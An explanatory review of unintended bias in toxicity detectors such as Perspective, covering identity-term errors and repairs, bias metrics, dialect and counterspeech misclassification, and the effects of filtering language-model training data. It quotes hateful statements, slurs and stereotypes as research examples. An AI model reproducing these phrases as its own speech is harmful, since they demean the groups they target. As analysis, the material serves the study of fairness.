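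A neural network can also use the other words, so in principle it could learn that "gay" is harmless in "I am a gay man". But it needs examples to learn from, and the counts imply that only about 370 harmless comments in the collection of nearly 160,000 contained the word. Dixon and colleagues explain that with so few, the network had little to correct it when it treated every use of the word alike. Short comments made this worse because they were more often toxic. "I am a gay man" is short, and its other words give almost no evidence of whether it is abusive.

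### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding the missing examples. They wrote a list of 51 identity terms by hand and looked for those that were overrepresented in toxic comments. They then added passages from Wikipedia articles containing these terms to the training data as harmless text. They assumed the articles wouldn't be abusive, and when they had 1,000 of the passages labelled to check, 99.5 percent were harmless. This took much less work than searching for harmless comments containing the terms, which were rare.

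The researchers added enough harmless text to bring the share of toxic examples for each term down to the average for the whole collection. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, so that a few long articles couldn't make up for a lack of short harmless texts. They added 4,620 texts in total. By a rough calculation from the published frequencies, "gay" alone would have needed about 3,200.

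To test the result, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates and inserted each identity term in turn. Some templates were harmless, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", and others were abusive, such as "I hate all ___". This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Because every term appeared in the same sentences, a detector should do equally well on each term. The researchers defined unintended bias as a difference in performance between terms.

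The researchers compared three versions of the same network: the original, the repaired one, and a control trained with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles. They included the control to check whether any extra encyclopedia text would have the same effect. They trained each version ten times because results vary between runs.

| Measure | Original | Random text added | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
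| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Differences in false positive rate | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Differences in false negative rate | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

For the last two rows, the researchers added up the absolute gaps between each term's error rate and the overall rate. Since no gap can exceed 1, a total of 74 must cover more than one training run, presumably all ten. If so, the average gap in false positive rates fell from about 15 percentage points per term to a little over 10. The repair reduced the gaps by just under a third with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary comments, and the random text didn't help.

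Adding only harmless examples might have taught the network to overlook abuse containing the same words. This doesn't seem to have happened on the templates, where false negative rates also became more even. But Zhang and colleagues point out that these sums don't measure accuracy. A detector that gives every sentence the same score gets a perfect score of zero, so the sums are useful only alongside a measure such as AUC.

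Zhang and colleagues proposed a repair that needs no extra text. It weights each training comment, so that some mistakes count for more than others. In the whole collection, 9.6 percent of comments are toxic, compared with 57.4 percent of those with "gay". The weighted share for "gay" falls to 9.6 percent if each toxic comment with the word gets a weight of 0.096/0.574, or about 0.17, and each harmless one gets 0.904/0.426, or about 2.1. In their experiments, this reduced the bias about as well as changing the data did, but it also requires someone to list the identity terms first.

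The harm a biased score does depends on how a site uses it. If a site removes everything above a threshold, people will find it harder to discuss gay rights there. But Dixon and colleagues also describe a site that reviews every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores. There, harmless comments containing "gay" would appear sooner than other harmless comments, which would put people who hadn't used the word at a disadvantage.

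### Which comments get the wrong order

Differences in error rates depend on the chosen threshold, and Perspective's customers chose their own. Dixon and colleagues had also proposed a measure without a threshold, but they later found that it could mislead when groups had different shares of toxic comments. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, replaced it with three versions of AUC. Each compares a different selection of toxic and harmless comments:

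- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the group.
- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares toxic comments that don't mention the group with harmless comments that do. A low value means that harmless mentions of the group score too high.
- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares harmless comments that don't mention the group with toxic comments that do. A low value means that abuse mentioning the group scores too low.

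Suppose a detector gives twelve comments these invented scores:

| | Toxic | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions gay people | 0.95, 0.92, 0.85 | 0.82, 0.70, 0.30 |
| Doesn't mention them | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |

BPSN AUC compares the toxic scores in the bottom row with the harmless scores in the top row, which gives nine pairs. The toxic comment at 0.90 scores higher than all three harmless ones, the one at 0.80 scores higher than two, and the one at 0.60 scores higher than only one. That makes six correct pairs out of nine, or 0.67. Subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC are both a perfect 1, and the AUC for all twelve comments is fairly high at 0.92. But no single threshold works for both groups of comments. At 0.55, the site flags two harmless comments about gay people, and at 0.83 it misses two of the toxic comments that don't mention gay people.

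Borkan and colleagues used these measures to compare the first version of Perspective's toxicity model with the sixth, which Jigsaw had trained with the repair and launched in August 2018. On the template sentences, BPSN AUC improved a great deal for the worst terms:

| Term | First version | Sixth version |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |
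| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The 0.43 for "homosexual" is worse than chance. A harmless sentence with that word usually scored higher than an abusive sentence about someone else. Yet the detector could separate abusive from harmless text when both contained the word (subgroup AUC 0.98), because the word had raised the scores of both.

Some of this increase remained after the repair. Borkan and colleagues also measured how often harmless sentences with a term scored higher than other harmless sentences. For "gay," this happened about 98 percent of the time in the first version and 97 percent in the sixth. The measure doesn't account for the size of the difference, so both sentences may have scored well below any sensible threshold. The result therefore matters more to a moderator who reviews comments in order of score than to one who only reviews those above a threshold.

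In the Wikipedia data, the word "bisexual" was rarer in toxic comments than in comments overall, so its frequency alone should have lowered its score. But in the first version of Perspective, harmless sentences with "bisexual" scored higher than other harmless sentences about 85 percent of the time. One possible explanation is that the network treats words with similar uses alike, so "bisexual" picked up some of the toxicity the network had learned to associate with "gay". If so, counting how often each term appears in toxic comments will miss some terms that need repair.

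### Swapping one group for another

Another way to test for this bias is to compare a sentence's score with that of a counterfactual, the same sentence with a different identity term. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of toxicity classifiers that rated "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" harmless. In *CS Comps Replication*, a Carleton College student project that repeated some of this work, the detector scored "Some people are straight" at 0.03, the same sentence with "black" at 0.47, and the one with "gay" at 0.99.

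The test needs no human labels, and anyone who can send text to a detector can run it. Garg and colleagues also tried three ways of training a detector to pass it. "Blindness" hides which group a comment names, for instance by replacing every identity term with the same placeholder. But if comments that mention any group are more often toxic, the placeholder becomes evidence of abuse, and the detector may treat all groups equally badly. "Counterfactual augmentation" adds copies of training comments with the identity terms swapped. "Counterfactual logit pairing" penalises the network during training when its raw outputs for the original and swapped comments differ.

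Sentences that differ only in the group they name shouldn't always get equal scores. Garg and colleagues note that a comment may rely on a stereotype about one group that doesn't exist for another. "Of course the Jew kept the change" (an invented example) repeats an old antisemitic stereotype, while the same sentence about a Canadian is merely odd, so a good detector should score them differently. Swapping group names is therefore most reliable as a test on plainly harmless sentences, which no swap should turn into abuse.

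*Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) extends the method to people's names. If a name appears mostly in hostile discussions, a detector may learn to associate it with hostility, just as it did with "gay". The study found such associations with the names of well-known people. A harmless comment about an unpopular politician could therefore score higher than the same comment about someone else.

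### The 2019 competition

In April 2019, Jigsaw launched a competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, to build a toxicity detector with less of this bias. Entrants trained their detectors on about 1.8 million comments from the Civil Comments collection. For part of the collection, raters had also recorded which genders, religions, races, sexual orientations and disabilities each comment mentioned. Their labels included references that a word search would miss, such as "same-sex marriage".

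MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning tests from OpenAI that reuses the competition, includes code for the scoring formula. A quarter of the score was the ordinary AUC for all comments. The rest came in equal parts from subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC, each combined across nine groups with a special average:

M = ((m₁⁻⁵ + m₂⁻⁵ + … + m₉⁻⁵) / 9)^(−1/5),

where m₁ to m₉ are the values for the nine groups. This average gives extra weight to the worst results. If a detector scored 0.95 for eight groups and 0.60 for the ninth, the ordinary average would be 0.91, but M would be about 0.83. Entrants therefore couldn't easily hide a failure on one group behind good results for the others.

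More than 3,000 teams took part. According to Conversation AI, the winners used BERT models and weighted training comments by the identities they mentioned, an idea similar to one Zhang and colleagues later described. The scores were close together. CLIST's *Standings Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* (2019) lists 0.947 for the team in fourth place and 0.934 for the team in 1,034th.

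The nine groups were men, women, gay or lesbian people, Christians, Jews, Muslims, black people, white people and people with a mental illness. Raters had also labelled mentions of transgender people, but the score did not count them as a separate group. Only about 2,500 comments mentioned transgender people, and Jigsaw may have thought this was too few for reliable results. But leaving the group out meant that a team could do badly on these comments with almost no effect on its score.

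Jigsaw deserves credit for doing much of this in public. It published figures on the failure, released the data and code that others needed to study it, and reported unflattering results. Google also acknowledged in *Fairness matters* (Hutchinson, 2018) that Perspective could score positive uses of "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" incorrectly. Hartmann and colleagues consider this openness rare among commercial providers. Jigsaw also benefited from it. Conversation AI credited the public demo with helping it find and fix problems, and Rieder and Skop describe the competitions as a cheap source of technical ideas.

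As of April 2018, according to ConceptNet, Jigsaw gave customers only general advice to review the results by hand and didn't mention this bias. The demo had also begun to label low-scoring text "not toxic", which hid many of the odd scores without changing the underlying model.

### Real comments and unlisted groups

The repair worked less well on real comments than on templates. When Borkan and colleagues tested the first and sixth versions of Perspective on Civil Comments, they found more bias than the template sentences had revealed. The sixth version did better than the first for most groups in comments under 100 characters, where the bias had been worst and Jigsaw had added the most text. Across comments of all lengths, much less changed. Results for black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless text, didn't improve even on short comments. Conversation AI itself summarized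 the test on real comments as "mixed results".

This is roughly what one would expect from the method. A template sentence is short and clearly either abusive or harmless, and the identity term is often the only unusual word in it. In a real comment about a gay rights march, the term appears alongside words such as "protest", "hate" and "attack", which may raise the score too. Training the network on encyclopedia passages about gay people makes it less likely to score the word "gay" as toxic, but may not stop it from giving a high score to an angry but harmless argument about gay rights.

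A later test that swapped identity terms suggests that large differences remained even in simple sentences. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* reports scores for 198 phrases in English, French and German. "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32 percent, compared with 3 percent for the same sentence with "French man". A harmless statement by a "gay man" scored 30 percent in English, 5 percent in French and 71 percent in German. The English scores are far below the 87 percent of 2017, but the sentences differ, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the tool improved. The German score is high enough for the statement to be flagged at some thresholds. Jigsaw added text from Wikipedia to balance English comments, so a repair in one language wouldn't automatically fix another.

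A new model can also bring the problem back. Jigsaw found that small networks trained to imitate large ones, like the one it trained from BERT, often had more identity-related bias than would be expected from their overall accuracy. The repair therefore needs to be checked again whenever the supplier replaces the model.

Jigsaw's own researchers chose the 51 terms on the list. The terms in their published charts include "Taoist", "millennial" and "Canadian", but not "immigrant", "refugee" or "sex worker", even though "I am a black sex worker" was one of the worst results in the 2017 tests. Rieder and Skop point out that the list covers ethnicity, sexual orientation, age and disability but has no terms for social class. If a group isn't on the list, nobody adds harmless examples for it and the template test doesn't cover it, so a detector can pass the test while still scoring that group's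 comments too high.

Meta compiled a longer list from words people use to describe themselves, rather than from common dictionary terms, and invited others to add to it. The list probably covers more groups, but people keep inventing new names for themselves, and some comments refer to a group without naming it. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues argue in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* that word lists and templates miss such references and produce swaps that ignore grammar and context. They used large language models to write more natural variations.

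Even a complete list of group names would address only the errors those names cause. A detector can also rate a comment as more toxic because of the dialect it is written in, when it contains no identity term.

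## Errors on dialect, reclaimed slurs and counterspeech

Ready-made detectors also misjudge speech by members of groups that are often targets of abuse and by people who defend those groups. Friends may greet each other with a word that a stranger would use as an insult, and someone who argues against a racist claim usually has to repeat it. Whether the words are abusive depends on who wrote them and why, but a detector is given only the text.

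### What the text leaves out

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the group it targets use among themselves, in solidarity or pride. In an invented example, the comment "Morning, queers!" appears 100 times on a forum, 70 times as a greeting between friends who use the word for themselves and 30 times as an insult from strangers. The detector has to give all 100 comments the same score because their text is identical. If the site's threshold is below that score, the site flags every comment, including the 70 greetings. If the threshold is above it, the site publishes every comment, including the 30 insults. The most accurate score is 0.3, the share of insults, but more training data or a larger network can't separate the two uses.

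Detectors can also mistake quoted abuse for abuse. Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. A person who writes "My boss called me a cripple today" mentions a slur without using it against anyone. The words "my boss called me" show that the writer is reporting the slur, so a detector could in principle learn the difference. But people use abusive words more often than they mention them, so the training data may contain too few mentions to outweigh the link between the slur and abuse.

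### African American English

African American English is a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, spoken by many Black Americans and some other people. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) compared Perspective's toxicity scores for phrases in this dialect and their equivalents in general American English. "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95 percent and "I saw him yesterday" 6 percent. "Wussup, n*gga!" scored 90 percent and "What's up, bro!" 7 percent. Speakers of the dialect understand all four phrases as harmless.

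To find out where such scores come from, the researchers examined two collections of tweets widely used to train hate-speech detectors, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. Crowd workers had labelled the tweets, and a separate program estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. African American English correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (0.36).

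Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection mislabeled as "offensive" 46.3 percent of the African American English tweets that belonged in other categories, compared with 9.0 percent of such tweets in white-aligned English. The other categories included hate speech as well as harmless tweets, so these figures aren't quite false positive rates for harmless speech. The same classifier was right about 94.3 percent of all the African American English tweets. Both figures can be true only if at least 88 percent of those tweets were labeled "offensive". The builders of the smaller collection had searched Twitter for terms from a database of hate speech, so it contained very little harmless African American English for a classifier to learn from.

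When the researchers applied this classifier to a much larger set of tweets, it assigned the label "offensive" an average probability of 38.7 percent for tweets in African American English and 18.5 percent for tweets in white-aligned English. In another set, where Twitter users stated their race, the averages were 20.0 percent for Black users and 13.5 percent for white users. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five Twitter collections and found a gap between the dialects for all five.

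Part of the problem was that raters didn't know who had written the tweets. Sap and colleagues asked three separate groups of crowd workers to rate a sample of 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each group. The first group saw only the text, the second saw the text and its likely dialect, and the third saw the text and the author's likely race. The table gives the share of answers in which a rater called a tweet in African American English offensive.

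| What raters saw | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The extra information made raters more lenient, though dialect had no statistically significant effect on whether they were offended themselves. The experiment can't show how much of this leniency came from better understanding. The second and third groups had read in their instructions that "n*gga" and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in African American English, so some raters may have just applied that. About three quarters of the raters were white, and others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

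People who score higher on a scale of racist beliefs are more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, according to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on that scale.

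Better labels would help but may not be enough. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a detector can learn to associate the dialect with abuse even if every label is correct. As with the word "gay", this can happen if most of the training examples in the dialect are abusive.

### Drag queens and mock insults

*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) examines "mock impoliteness", the playful insults that LGBTQ people exchange, partly to cope with hostility. It compares Perspective's toxicity scores for drag queens' tweets with those for tweets from other accounts, including white nationalists' accounts. Some of the drag queens had higher average scores than the white nationalists.

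An account's average score doesn't show which tweets the detector got wrong. Some of the drag queens' tweets may have been unkind, and white nationalists can write politely. But the comparison shows that if a site used the average to decide which accounts to review first, its moderators would reach some of the drag queens before the white nationalists. Hartmann and colleagues cite this study and the HateCheck tests as evidence that Perspective leads sites to remove reclaimed slurs too often.

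### Counterspeech that repeats the abuse

Counterspeech is speech that answers or condemns abuse. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested detectors on hateful statements paired with replies written by human experts. In one pair, the statement claims that Jews are "born greedy", and the reply repeats the phrase to explain that the charge comes from medieval stereotypes. Across 1,826 pairs about hate or misinformation, the longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words.

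A good detector would flag every hateful statement and none of the replies. The table gives the results for Perspective and GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best language model at the time. The researchers asked GPT-4 whether each text was hate speech.

| Detector | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, toxicity | 20% | 37% |
| Perspective, identity attack | 21% | 33% |
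| Perspective, insult | 4% | 61% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

The toxicity score flagged 20 percent of the replies, with a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points because the sample was small, and still missed more than a third of the hateful statements. Perspective's insult score flagged few replies but missed most of the hateful statements.

Quotation marks seemed to make wrong flags more likely, although they ought to help a detector recognise a mention. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 29 percent of the replies that contained them, compared with 7 percent of the others. Few replies had quotation marks and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the older models showed the same pattern. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote word for word when the original is especially nasty, so replies with quotation marks contain harsher words.

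The error rate also depended on which group the reply defended. GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, wrongly flagged 14 percent of replies defending Jewish people but less than 1 percent of those defending migrants. As with identity terms, some group names seem to count as evidence of hate even when the writer is defending the group.

The researchers reduced these errors by changing GPT-4's instructions to explain the difference between use and mention, give examples, and tell the model to identify which one applied before deciding. The share of replies GPT-4 wrongly flagged fell from 8.9 to 1.6 percent, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80.0 to 77.6 percent. Perspective takes no instructions, so a customer can't correct it this way.

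Gligorić and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the replies, and some readers might have objected to a few of them. They warn that if a filter exempts mentions, abusers can evade it by repeating a slur while pretending to discuss it.

### German tweets and Indian insults

A detector can also score the same text as more toxic in one language than in another. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) scored about 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries. The median toxicity score was 0.075 in Austria, Germany and Switzerland and 0.023 in the other countries. To check whether the German tweets were actually more toxic, they machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The German version typically scored 0.085 higher. For Italian tweets, the difference was close to zero.

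Machine translation might have softened the German insults, so the researchers translated Italian tweets into both German and English, and got similar results. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English ones, although encyclopedia articles are rarely toxic in any language.

The gap was larger for tweets with high German scores, the ones a site acts on. At a threshold of 0.7, a site would have removed ten times more tweets in German than in English translation. Across all the thresholds the researchers tried, the median increase was about 430 percent.

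Nogara and colleagues couldn't find the cause of Perspective's bias toward rating German text as more toxic. Neither umlauts nor particular words explained it. A few scores, identical to eight decimal places, made up more than a tenth of the German results, which suggests a fault in the model. The bias also casts doubt on published research, such as an earlier study that used Perspective to conclude that German Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory were more toxic than English ones.

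For English as people write it in India, the errors went in both directions. Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, give these pairs of sentences with Perspective's scores:

| Sentence | Score | Changed word | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are a Tamilian! | 0.74 | Californian | 0.17 |
| Madarchod, let it go! | 0.10 | Motherfucker | 0.97 |

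Perspective gave a high score to "Tamilian", a harmless word for a person from the Tamil-speaking part of southern India, and a low score to "madarchod", a seriously insulting Hindi swear word that Indians also use in English posts. Each sentence is in English apart from that one word, so these examples don't measure how well Perspective handled text written entirely in Hindi.

To find such words without a ready-made list, Ghosh and colleagues searched 73 million tweets from India and six other countries for terms that were unusually common in one country's high-scoring tweets. They put each noun or name into 33 template sentences to see how it changed the score, then asked people in each country how offensive the words were. In India, one group of words, which included "muslim" and "feminist", raised scores, but raters found it no more offensive than a group that had little effect. Raters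 in Nigeria did find the score-raising group more offensive, so the scores there may have been partly justified. The researchers also found insults specific to Indian politics, such as "presstitute" for a journalist, that Perspective scored too low.

### Could the dialect gaps be accurate?

Sap and colleagues found that the classifier rated tweets in African American English as twice as likely, on average, to be offensive as tweets in the other dialect, but this doesn't prove bias by itself. Tweets in African American English may on average contain more insults or deal with more heated topics, in which case an accurate detector would also give them higher average scores. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects, and they acknowledged that testing this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms.

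They checked whether a single word was responsible by removing all the tweets containing a given word, recalculating the correlation between dialect and label, and repeating this for every word in the vocabulary. Almost all the correlations held up. The exception was for the label "hateful" in the larger collection, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without "n*gga" and "n*ggas". A single word therefore doesn't explain most of the gap, but a general difference in rudeness or topic still could.

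The rater experiment is stronger evidence because all three groups judged the same sample of tweets, so a difference in topic can't explain why raters became more lenient when they learned the likely dialect.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) had a language model continue tweets written in African American English and white-aligned English. Perspective scored at least one of 25 continuations above 0.5 for 72 percent of the African American English tweets and 59 percent of the white-aligned English tweets. Human raters, however, found the continuations about equally toxic, with averages of 0.11 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. There were only 100 samples for each dialect, and because a model wrote the continuations, the result doesn't directly show how toxic people's own tweets are.

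Some evidence also suggests that the gap was modest in everyday use. When Sap and colleagues scored random tweets with Perspective in December 2018, the correlation between African American English and toxicity was only 0.06. It was 0.31 and 0.45 in the two training collections, but those contain far more abuse than ordinary Twitter. Even when the overall correlation is weak, there can be large errors on particular phrases, such as the 95 percent score for "I saw his ass yesterday".

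The program that estimates dialect relies on vocabulary, so it may confuse a dialect with slang or a topic. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used it on web pages and asked native speakers of African American English to check the results. The speakers found features of the dialect in only 45 percent of the pages that the program gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. They found them in 23 percent of the pages it scored above 0.9, because many of these were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The program was built for tweets and probably works better on them.

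The evidence is good enough to conclude that detectors score some harmless African American English too high, but not to determine how much of the average gap in scores is error. The evidence of error in Perspective's German scores is stronger because translation kept the content nearly the same.

### Filtering the text that models learn from

These errors have a further effect when a developer uses a toxicity detector to remove high-scoring documents from a language model's training text. Welbl and colleagues tested this with Perspective and C4, a collection of about 365 million web documents. They trained a model with 1.4 billion adjustable numbers on all of C4 and on three filtered versions:

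| Threshold | Documents kept |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 57% |
| 0.05 | 22% |

Only 0.6 percent of C4 scored 0.5 or higher, the range researchers usually call toxic. So even at the mildest threshold, at most one in 25 of the discarded documents scored in that range.

The filter made the model less toxic, and human raters agreed. For 44 percent of harmless prompts, the original model produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score above 0.5. With the strictest filter, this fell to 17 percent.

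To measure the cost, the researchers used the model's loss, which reflects how well it predicts real text:

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ),

where n is the number of word pieces in the text and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to each piece that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Another common measure, perplexity, is e^L. It can be read as the number of equally likely pieces the model is effectively choosing between.

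The strictest filter raised the model's loss by 0.17 even on documents that Perspective scored below 0.1, and by 0.9 on those it scored at 0.5 or higher. Overall, the model predicted C4 text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its accuracy fell from 50.1 to 34.9 percent.

Filtering raised the loss more for some groups than for others. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, but the filtered models did worse on the sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, the loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. On tweets in African American English, the original model's loss was already 5.53, compared with 4.77 for white-aligned English (perplexities of about 250 and 118), and filtering widened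 the gap. Dialect was rare in the training text to begin with, so removing even a small amount took away most of what the model could learn from.

Filtering also made Perspective less useful for testing the finished model. Of the texts from the most strictly filtered model that Perspective scored above 0.5, 30.2 percent contained the word "gay". After the strongest measures against toxicity, human raters found no harm in most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75.

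Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar damage from methods that don't filter the original training text. They tried four ways to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic, all based on labelled comments from Jigsaw's Civil Comments collection. One trained the model further on harmless comments, two steered its choice of words as it generated text, and one generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

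One of the steering methods multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. With the other method, the bias grew as the steering got stronger. The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on tweets in white-aligned English, and at the strongest steering setting the ratio reached almost 400. The tweets expressed the same content in both dialects, so topic doesn't explain the difference. Crowd workers also found that the adjusted models went off topic more often when the prompt was in African American English. Some users would have to change how they write for a chatbot with this problem to understand them properly.

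### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Developers still filter training text for toxicity, which *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) calls a common practice. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed the filtering methods in 55 technical reports on language models. In their tests, such filters removed harmful text but also left vulnerable groups less well represented. Many companies don't publish their training data, so it is hard to know how many developers still used Perspective. But its labels will stay in use after Perspective is gone. For example, the filtering tools for Dolma, an open collection used to train the OLMo models, include a small classifier trained on Jigsaw's data.

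Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated filters on web documents in African American English and in white mainstream English. Thirteen, including filters for toxicity, language and quality, were more likely to remove the African American English. A list of banned words can also remove the dialect disproportionately. The list used for the web-text collection C4 reduced the number of documents that a dialect program classed as African American English from about 447,000 to about 281,000, a loss of 37 percent, compared with about 8 percent for all documents. Many of the lost documents may not have been in the dialect, though.

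In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) also found the clearest bias in a word list. They examined sentences from the web that at least one of four filters had flagged. A list of sexual terms flagged 77 percent of those that mentioned transgender people and 48 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people (people who aren't transgender). The Dolma classifier didn't show a comparable gap. Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of the flagged ones. That figure probably overstates the usual error rate, because the researchers oversampled sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

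The damage that Welbl and colleagues measured may now come from filters other than the toxicity filter. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, compared Dolma's filter scores for slang terms with how well a model trained on Dolma predicted sentences containing them. The toxicity scores were not significantly related to the model's performance, but the quality scores were. A developer who replaces only the toxicity filter might still lose much of this language.

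Another option is to keep the toxic text and correct the model's behaviour later. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* tested this by adding posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, to a model's training data. The model became more toxic as the share of these posts grew, but after the researchers steered it away from toxic output, it was less toxic than models trained on a smaller share. This is probably because a model has to learn what toxicity looks like before anyone can steer it away. However, Xu and colleagues found that steering can damage a model's grasp of African American English, so developers who use it still need to test it on different dialects.

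## Why abuse without hostile words scores low

Toxicity detectors rely heavily on particular words, so they flag harmless speech and miss abuse. Implicit abuse demeans a group through stereotype, irony, coded language or implication, without a slur or an open insult. It tends to score low because much of what makes it abusive isn't in the text.

### From a friendly comment to an accusation

Suppose someone posts this invented comment on a neighbourhood forum: "The new Roma family next door seems nice. We've started locking the shed." It implies that Roma people steal. A reader reaches that conclusion in several steps:

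1. The two sentences belong together, so the writer locks the shed because of the family.
2. People lock sheds to keep thieves out, so the writer expects the family to steal.
3. The writer doesn't mention anything the family has done, only that they are Roma.
4. There is an old stereotype that Roma people steal, and the writer relies on readers knowing it.
5. "Seems nice" doesn't withdraw the accusation, but it lets the writer deny having made one.

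A detector can score the comment without taking any of these steps. Imagine a very simple detector that starts at −2.0, adds a number for each word it has learned about, and uses the function σ to convert the total to a score between 0 and 1. Say "Roma" adds 0.9, "family" −0.3, "nice" −0.5 and "locking" 0.1. Then

score = σ(−2.0 + 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.1) = σ(−1.8) ≈ 0.14.

Without "seems nice", the score would be 0.21, so the friendly words lowered it. If the writer had started "sharing" the shed (−0.1), the comment would be harmless but score almost the same, 0.12. "The new Roma family next door are scum" would score 0.93 if "scum" added 4.0.

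Real networks also take account of how words combine, and one trained on a lot of web text may have learned the stereotype about Roma people. But it learns to use that stereotype in scoring only if the training labels mark such comments as toxic, and raters miss implied abuse too. *How toxic is antisemitism?* (Mihaljević and Steffen, 2023) cites a comment from Jigsaw's public data that refers to "occultist blood suckers" and accuses "zionists" of wanting a world war. Its average toxicity label from 54 crowd workers was only 0.33.

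### Six kinds of implicit hate

ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Hatred*, sorted implicit hate into six kinds, which covered 98.6 percent of the implicit hate in their sample. The table's last column gives the share of each kind that their best detector missed.

| Kind | Example from the collection | What it implies | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incitement | "Hitler was Germany – Germans shall rise again!" | Nazism should return | 36% |
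| White grievance | "Black lives matter and white lives don't? Sounds racist" | White people are the real victims of racism | 30% |
| Stereotype or misinformation | "Can someone tell the black people in Chicago to stop killing one another…" | Black people are violent | 23% |
| Inferiority | "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white" | Other people make places worse | 12% |
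| Irony | "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans" | Disney hires only foreigners or non-white people | 9% |
| Threat or intimidation | "All immigration of non-whites should be ended" | Non-white people should lose rights | 6% |

Inferiority includes dehumanising comparisons, such as likening people to insects or a disease. Any of the six kinds can contain coded references, such as the hashtag #WPWW ("white pride world wide") or triple parentheses around a word, which mark someone as Jewish. Such symbols appeared in 15 of 100 hateful tweets that the best detector missed.

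The examples come from 4.7 million tweets that American hate groups posted between 2015 and 2017. ElSherief and colleagues filtered out openly offensive tweets and had three crowd workers label each tweet in a sample of the rest. The workers labeled 4,909 tweets implicitly hateful, 933 explicitly hateful and 13,291 not hateful. All three workers agreed on less than half of the tweets. They agreed so rarely on the kind of hate that the researchers trained three assistants to label it instead.

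The researchers then compared Perspective with detectors they had trained on these tweets. F1 combines the two percentages in the table as 2PR/(P + R), where R is the share of hateful tweets flagged and P is the share of flagged tweets that were hateful.

| Detector | Hateful tweets flagged | Flagged tweets that were hateful | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 61.3% | 50.1% | 55.2 |
| Word-count model | 67.7% | 61.4% | 64.4 |
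| BERT | 66.0% | 72.1% | 68.9 |
| BERT with extra paraphrased examples | 73.2% | 67.8% | 70.4 |

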